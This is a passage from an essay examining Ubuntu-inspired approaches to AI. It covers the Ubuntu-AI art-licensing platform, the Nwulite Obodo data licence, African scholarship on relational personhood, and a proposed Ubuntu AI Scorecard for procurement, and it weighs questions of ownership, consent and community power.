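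Shipping finished goods from Africa to buyers abroad adds to carbon emissions and takes much of the profit, so Eglash and Bennett looked to Detroit, where the team already worked with small, worker-owned shops, many of them in Black communities. Eglash suggests "designed in Africa, made in Detroit" as a slogan. He and Bennett planned to use a further grant from the University of Michigan to bring together six students, six Detroit artisans and African artists. The Detroit groups would adapt designs licensed through Ubuntu-AI, make products with tools such as laser cutters and 3D printers, and sell them through the team's Detroit platform, Artisanal Futures.

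In an early test, the team used a licensed artwork from Ubuntu-AI and a photograph of a partner in Detroit to produce a portrait of him in the artist's style, which was based on traditional Ethiopian art. The artist's licence covers only her own picture. The group objection therefore applies to Ubuntu-AI itself, because other painters work in the same tradition and the platform has no way to ask for their consent or pay them.

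The project also led to a 2025 chapter in the Oxford Intersections series, *Ubuntu AI: Machine Learning for Regenerative Design Ecologies*.

### How far the artists own it

So far the contributors mostly act separately. Each artist uploads her own work, negotiates her own price and keeps the fee. The team concedes that a lottery sounds "depersonalized and individualized", and that description fits the licensing at least as well. In the later web version, the team still only promises the forums and deliberation software it announced in 2023. Neither that version nor the Stamps article reports any transfer of control to the artists.

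Eglash and colleagues have a reasonable defence. They describe the early design as temporary scaffolding that changes as users contribute ideas, and they say they are asking the artists how they want AI used. Four hundred people in seven countries, most of them strangers, could hardly have run a platform before it was built. But the team has not said what would trigger handing control to the artists. Until it does, the artists depend on the goodwill of a university team, much as users of a company's platform depend on its managers.

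Income is the other gap. Eglash and colleagues promise the artists all net profit from licensing, but neither they nor the later accounts say how much that is. Their discussion of copyright gives a reason to expect little. They report the legal scholar Opderbeck's argument that courts have allowed some automated copying on the assumption that it would not hurt the creator's sales, whereas AI can now compete with the artists it trained on. They add that stronger copyright may not help, because rich companies can buy large archives, as OpenAI did through its agreements with Shutterstock and the Associated Press. A company that can license millions of pictures from Shutterstock will pay Ubuntu-AI only for something it cannot get there. The artists' descriptions of their methods might qualify, but a collection of 400 people's work gives Ubuntu-AI little bargaining power.

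For now, Ubuntu-AI is mainly a better form of individual consent, with a marketplace attached. It helps artists who want to sell licences and protects those who don't. Joint ownership could weaken this protection. If contributors took over and a majority voted to sell the whole collection to a company, someone would have to decide whether an artist who voted against the sale could withdraw her pictures. The simplest solution would be to let her do so before the sale, while the remaining artists negotiate one price together.

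### The Nwulite Obodo licence

A group can also set terms together without running a platform. Okorie and Omino, legal scholars in South Africa and Kenya, led the design of the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, which they and their colleagues launched in Dakar in September 2024. The license is for African datasets, especially language data.

Okorie and Omino designed their licence in response to ordinary open licences, which give everyone the same rights. In one of their examples, based on conversations with African researchers, a group collects material in 20 languages and its funder releases everything without restrictions. A global technology company uses it to build a translation tool, then charges more than the contributors' schools can afford. Okorie and Omino compare this with a South African case in which the Constitutional Court held that copyright law could not treat blind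 readers as if they had the same access to books as everyone else. The case concerned a state's duties to disabled people, so it doesn't oblige anyone to license data differently, but it supports their general point that identical rules can be unfair to people in very different positions.

*The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, by CIPIT, the Kenyan law centre that helped create the licence, explains its terms. Users in developing countries may use, change and share a dataset within the developing world for free. They must credit the contributors and release any modified version on the same or similar terms. Users elsewhere must also pay royalties or provide some other benefit before they use the data. Anyone who breaks the terms loses their rights automatically, but regains them by correcting the breach within 30 days. A separate "split sheet" lets contributors record what each did and agree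 on percentage shares.

Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl: An experiment in equitable data licensing*, explains that "developing" covers every country the World Bank does not class as high-income. The dataset's provider decides what benefit to ask for. Okorie and Omino suggest money, access to computers, or a joint project in which the people who made the dataset help build the product. A joint project could give contributors some influence over an AI system, though not ownership of it.

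Sources disagree about how far the licence limits commercial use. CIPIT, like Okorie and Omino, writes that users in developing countries may sell what they make under the licence only outside the developing world. On that reading, a Kenyan start-up could sell a Dholuo dictation app in London but not to Dholuo speakers at home, which would defeat much of the licence's purpose. Tarkowski, however, finds no general limit on commercial use in the legal text.

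Tarkowski points out that Chinese companies owe nothing extra under the World Bank test, although some of the largest AI developers are Chinese. If China became a high-income country, the licence would still allow a five-year grace period. Researchers at the African AI company Lelapa AI wanted to distinguish between Africa and everywhere else instead, and their own Esethu licence does so.

The Dholuo recordings were the first dataset under the licence. Fifty-nine adults read sentences aloud in October and November 2025, producing about 51 hours of speech. Each consented to the collection, the intended use and the licence, and community representatives helped choose the licence after learning how the alternatives differed. Collective choice and individual consent can therefore work together. But Dholuo has more than four million speakers, so most people with an interest in the language had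 no part in the decision.

The terms published with the recordings also differ from the licence. Users from rich countries are only "encouraged" to form partnerships that benefit the community, whereas the licence requires a benefit. Users must also agree not to share the dataset again, although the licence allows sharing.

The Mozilla Foundation supported the licence's development and later commissioned a report from Tarkowski, who describes it as a single licence applied to a single dataset. At least one other dataset uses the licence, Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026), which has over 350 clips in English from four radio stations in northern Uganda. The broadcasters still own the original audio, so here the licence covers material that a community neither made together nor owns.

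Okorie and Omino admit that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms, let alone take them to court. They want governments to set and enforce a standard for AI developers. The difficulty of tracing misuse also weakens individual consent, because a signed refusal is of little use to an artist who cannot find out what a company trained on. A group with a lawyer may have a better chance of finding out. But the free licence to users in developing countries is irrevocable as long as they keep to its terms, so a Dholuo speaker who later regrets taking part cannot make them stop using her recordings.

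## Eglash among African scholars of Ubuntu and AI

When OpenAI announced its grants in May 2023, scholars had been writing about Ubuntu and AI for three years. Eglash's team credited two of them, Sabelo Mhlambi and Abeba Birhane. A third, Arthur Gwagwa, wrote with two colleagues in London about the place of Africa in AI ethics.

### From rationality to relationality

Mhlambi's 2020 paper begins with what makes someone a person. Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*, traces AI to a traditional Western view that personhood depends on rationality. According to Gwagwa and colleagues, Mhlambi believes this view exposes people who fall short of the standard to exclusion and discrimination. Wright's *Research summary* (2020) describes Mhlambi's alternative, in which people show their personhood in how they try to strengthen relations with others.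 Mhlambi concludes that the harms of AI, particularly those of automated decisions, violate relational personhood, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020).

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan to a market trader because people with similar records often default. If she complains about her individual rights, the question is whether the software treated her fairly. On Mhlambi's view, she could also complain that the refusal hurt her savings group, which was relying on her, and that nobody at the bank ever had to deal with her. Laws against discrimination already cover some of this, so his argument adds most when people other than the applicant are harmed too.

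It also affects how people should build AI. In an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), Mhlambi accepts that a process that looks for fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow". He wants developers to consider the dignity of everyone their AI affects.

Eglash shares the relational view of the person but uses it for a narrower purpose. He and his colleagues cite Mhlambi when they describe buyers and artists discussing the use of a picture, which they call a return to a "relational economy", and they add a way to pay the artist. They leave out people like the trader, who is neither a buyer nor an artist but has to live with a machine's decision. The project also moved faster than Mhlambi recommends, since the team's interim report came only four months after OpenAI's call for proposals.

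### Starting from the people AI harms

Birhane (2021), in *Algorithmic injustice*, argues that work on AI ethics should start from the people whom AI harms most, because their experience makes them better at recognising the harm. Birhane cites Wilson and others, who found that pedestrian-detection systems made more errors with dark-skinned people. Birhane thinks that adding more pictures of dark-skinned pedestrians to the training data would be too small a remedy, because someone also has to ask what a system is for, who benefits and who gets hurt. A face-recognition system that worked equally well on everyone, for example, could still help a government to spy on its citizens.

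Ubuntu is only one source of Birhane's argument, along with Black feminist thought, the Russian philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin, the study of complex systems, and a branch of cognitive science that treats knowledge as something people form by engaging with each other. The article develops the feminist and cognitive parts at length and gives Ubuntu a few sentences. Eglash's team therefore overstates Ubuntu's role in the argument when it credits Birhane with proposing Ubuntu as a guide for AI.

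Eglash and Birhane both distrust purely technical repairs and want to begin with people who have little power. Birhane deliberately offers criticism instead of a list of solutions. Eglash adds a practical remedy, but it leaves out Birhane's question about what the system is for. A larger collection of African pictures would help with the team's complaint that AI knew too little about African art, but this is close to the engineers' remedy unless the artists also gain some control over what companies do with the pictures.

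Ubuntu-AI starts with the artists it serves, while Birhane's approach might start with someone whom a medical or policing system has misjudged. Community owners could also miss such harms, which Birhane admits are hard to find because many are side effects that neither designers nor communities can see.

### Including Africa

Gwagwa and colleagues are more sympathetic to the existing principles of AI ethics. They cite a survey by Jobin and others, who found that guidelines around the world were converging on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what these words meant and how to act on them, and most came from rich countries. Gwagwa and colleagues want Ubuntu to reinforce the principles and guide their use in Africa.

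Their treatment of autonomy shows how this could work. In Western medical ethics, respecting someone's autonomy usually means letting her decide without undue pressure. Gwagwa and colleagues prefer the philosopher Polycarp Ikuenobe's account, in which the community helps her choose freely how to live, based on what she knows about her relations and circumstances. A health chatbot designed on this account might offer to include a patient's sister in a conversation about treatment, if the patient wanted her there.

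Like Eglash's two-level proposal, this combines universal principles with local control. But Gwagwa and colleagues let local values affect how a universal principle applies, while Eglash and colleagues keep the principles the same everywhere and make ownership local. Eglash therefore adds an economic proposal, but he says less about African governments and international bodies, which matter to Gwagwa and colleagues because the African Union has no effective way to make common rules.

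### Principles or ownership

Birhane mostly proposes principles, while Eglash turns Ubuntu into a matter of ownership and payment. That contrast is less accurate for Gwagwa and colleagues, who complain that African cobalt and data feed an industry whose wealth goes elsewhere. They point to Canada's acknowledgment of past injustice to its First Nations, especially over land, and write that someone should ask Africans on what terms they want to take part. But they do not say who should own a model or how much anyone should receive.

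The contrast has weakened further since then. Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) demands legal protection for communities' rights to the data they generate, a fair share of the benefits, and collective credit. It also calls for an end to "openwashing", in which large companies use open-source licences to obtain local labour without paying for it. Like the Nwulite Obodo licence, this proposal comes from African institutions and concerns property and income. Eglash's distinctive contribution is a marketplace he built around a general theory of who should own value.

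Ujamaa, a socialist idea of cooperative economics, is a more direct African source for shared ownership than Ubuntu, because it addresses who should own the farm and the Ubuntu maxim about persons does not. *Whose responsibility?*, a 2026 review of research on responsible AI, lists both among the values that global frameworks neglect. Julius Nyerere made Ujamaa Tanzania's policy, and in the 1970s his government moved millions of people into planned villages, often by force. Eglash, who opposes command economies, would have to separate the cooperative idea from that history.

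### Whether a community may overrule its members

If people become persons through a community, the community may seem entitled to overrule them. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti came close to this view in 1984. He argued that in African thought the community comes before the individual, and that people acquire personhood over time by taking on their obligations, and can fail to acquire it. As evidence he pointed to funerals, which are brief for a small child and elaborate for an elder. On this account duties come before rights, and a member has little basis for claiming a right against the group.

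The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye replied that Menkiti had gone too far. Gyekye agreed that people are social by nature, but held that they are also naturally able to reason and make moral choices. A child is therefore already a person, and what she achieves later is good character. Because people can judge the customs they grew up with, they can also reject them, and individuals have rights that the community should respect. Gyekye called this moderate communitarianism. He still allowed the community to set rights aside in some cases to protect its shared values, which led the philosopher Bernard Matolino to object that he remained close to Menkiti.

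Eglash and colleagues cite neither Menkiti nor Gyekye in their 2024 paper, but their universal rights are incompatible with Menkiti's view. Suppose a village owns its AI and the elders want the AI to discourage girls from going to school. If a girl's claims depend on her standing in the village, she has no grounds to object. Eglash therefore needs at least Gyekye's position, and a stronger one for basic rights, because a right the village could suspend to protect its values would not be universal in his sense.

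The best reply to the objection is that joint owners need not form the kind of community Menkiti describes. Menkiti distinguished a true collective, whose members think of themselves as "we", from an association that individuals join for their own purposes. Ubuntu-AI is an association. Most of its roughly 400 artists do not know each other, and an artist who dislikes a decision can still sell her work elsewhere. The danger is greater where people cannot easily leave, as when a language group owns the only AI that works in its language. But the reply also creates a problem for Eglash, because the more his communities resemble voluntary associations, the less they draw on Ubuntu.

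### Whether Ubuntu changes anything

Afrika Techno Policy, in a 2025 post that the University of Cape Town republished, describes a pattern in writing on Ubuntu and AI. An author lists familiar problems such as bias and lost privacy, introduces Ubuntu as an alternative to individualism, and praises care and solidarity, but doesn't show what anyone should do differently. Birhane makes a similar objection to the use of the name Ubuntu for a version of the Linux operating system since 2004, calling it "shallow tech sloganeering". The same complaint could apply to the name Ubuntu-AI, although Eglash's team at least explains where the word comes from.

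Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, doubts that Ubuntu is clear enough to guide AI. He asks how a developer is supposed to turn "a person is a person through others" into a design. He examines the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, and finds something like Ubuntu only in Benin's, which lists people, peace and solidarity among its concerns without using the term. South Africa mentioned Ubuntu in its interim constitution of 1993 but left it out of the final one.

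This is good evidence that governments have made little use of Ubuntu, but weaker evidence that they could not use it. Yilma chose the five countries because they had published strategies in English, and several of those strategies borrowed from the same foreign guidelines. If Western frameworks crowd out African ideas, as Gwagwa and colleagues believe, one would expect Ubuntu to be missing from the strategies.

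Eglash can answer Yilma's developer better than most because he can point to a working platform. However, almost all of its design would be the same without Ubuntu. The team's Detroit platform, Artisanal Futures, is also based on generative justice, and Eglash and colleagues explain it without appealing to Ubuntu.

Ubuntu would matter more if it led the team to do something that generative justice does not require. When an artist licenses a picture in a traditional style, for example, part of the fee could go to other painters in that tradition. The team could also require contributors to seek consensus before voting to sell the collection. Afrika Techno Policy exempts the proposals for a data commons from its criticism because they make this kind of change.

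### Harmony between unequal people

A group can look harmonious because some members cannot safely disagree. Afrika Techno Policy reports that Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025), writing on AI and sustainability, use African feminist ethics to criticise patriarchal readings of Ubuntu, which can keep women subordinate. They add that much of the harm from AI falls on African women. Mines and electronic waste dumps in the industry's supply chain often displace or harm women who farm or care for others. Mensah and van Wynsberghe would keep Ubuntu, but in a version that takes account of unequal power and obliges people to repair the harm they do.

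Mensah and van Wynsberghe's criticism applies to Eglash most directly when he gives ownership to those who generated the value. In Ghana, custom long reserved kente weaving for men, while women spun the thread. If "the weavers" jointly owned an AI trained on a collection of kente, most of the owners could be men. The spinners might argue that they helped create the cloth, but the men could decide whether spinning counted. A woman whose farm lies beside a cobalt mine would have an even weaker claim, because she contributed nothing to the collection.

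Eglash's best reply comes from his own examples. Among the Haudenosaunee, clan mothers could remove the men on the council, so women's power did not depend on the men's goodwill. A platform could adopt a similar rule, for instance by giving the women in each craft a veto over how its fees are shared. Eglash's team has made some effort to include women by recruiting artists partly through groups that work with women crafters. Eglash and colleagues also report that about half of the Detroit businesses in their study are female. This evidence shows that women take part, but not that they have the power to overrule anyone.

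### Who speaks for Ubuntu

A US university led Ubuntu-AI and an American AI company funded it, so one could fairly ask what entitles the project to speak for an African ethic. Birhane and Afrika Techno Policy come close to raising this objection, but neither directs it at Eglash. Birhane wrote two years before the platform existed, and Afrika Techno Policy does not mention it.

The project has never been purely American. Nayebare, who is Ugandan, is first author of the interim report, ahead of Eglash, and another of its six authors, Ussen Kimanuka, was at the Pan African University. Local managers recruited the artists. Five of the 2024 paper's seven authors were at Michigan, and the other two, Kimanuka and Ciira Maina, were at universities in Kenya. Working in the West does not disqualify anyone either, since Mhlambi published his paper through Harvard, Birhane wrote in Dublin, and Gwagwa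 was at Utrecht.

Eglash and colleagues find OpenAI's grant programme too limited in the same paper in which they thank the OpenAI Foundation for its support and declare no conflicts of interest. But a funder can shape a project without censoring it. The grant paid for a few months' work on a platform, whereas a slower process might have begun by asking artists whether they wanted one.

African co-authors also cannot speak for everyone whose ethic the project borrows. Nayebare comes from Uganda, while the word "Ubuntu" comes from southern Africa, and the artists live in seven countries with different traditions. A Ghanaian weaver, for example, might prefer to explain her work in Akan terms. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* warns of a related mistake in bioethics, where treating Ubuntu as Africa's only intellectual contribution hides other African thinkers,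 including those who start from movement and encounters with strangers.

The authors' nationalities therefore matter less than what the artists can decide. If the artists could rename the platform, change its rules or close it, they would not need the Michigan team to speak for them. So far the team has promised them control but has not given it to them.

### The Ubuntu AI Framework and Scorecard

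Mpho Primus, a computational linguist who co-directs an AI institute at the University of Johannesburg, proposes using Ubuntu in government policy. Primus (2026) announced a forthcoming "Ubuntu AI Framework" and "Ubuntu AI Scorecard" in *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework*, published in Tech Policy Press on 9 February. Both grew out of a meeting of researchers, artists, technologists and civil society groups, and build on the work of Gwagwa and colleagues.

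Primus starts from the fact that most AI in Africa comes from elsewhere. African countries therefore have to deal with foreign companies now, even as they build their own models and infrastructure. The Scorecard is for judging those deals on ownership, skills, control over data, governance, and social and economic effects. Suppose a health ministry receives two bids for translation software. The cheaper supplier would keep the data and run everything from abroad, while the other would train local engineers and store the data in the country. If the ministry looked only at price and accuracy, it might choose the first, but the Scorecard would give it reasons to pay more for the second.

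This approach has two advantages over Ubuntu-AI. A ministry with a large contract has more bargaining power than 400 artists. It can also set conditions for systems that affect people who never contributed a picture, such as patients, pupils and taxpayers. But the benefits go first to institutions, and a government could have strong national control over AI while giving its citizens no say. Ubuntu-AI at least deals with the artist directly and lets her set a price.

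A scorecard also has no force unless public bodies have to use it. Primus wants them to obtain enforceable conditions, but the article gives no weights or minimum scores, so it is unclear whether a bid could fail for leaving all the data abroad. In Research ICT Africa's *Governance beyond ethics* (2026), a fellow, Kaneunyenye, asks for "binding instruments and codified structures that are integrated with the law". A rule requiring ministries to publish each bidder's score, and to justify choosing a lower-scoring bid, would be a modest start.
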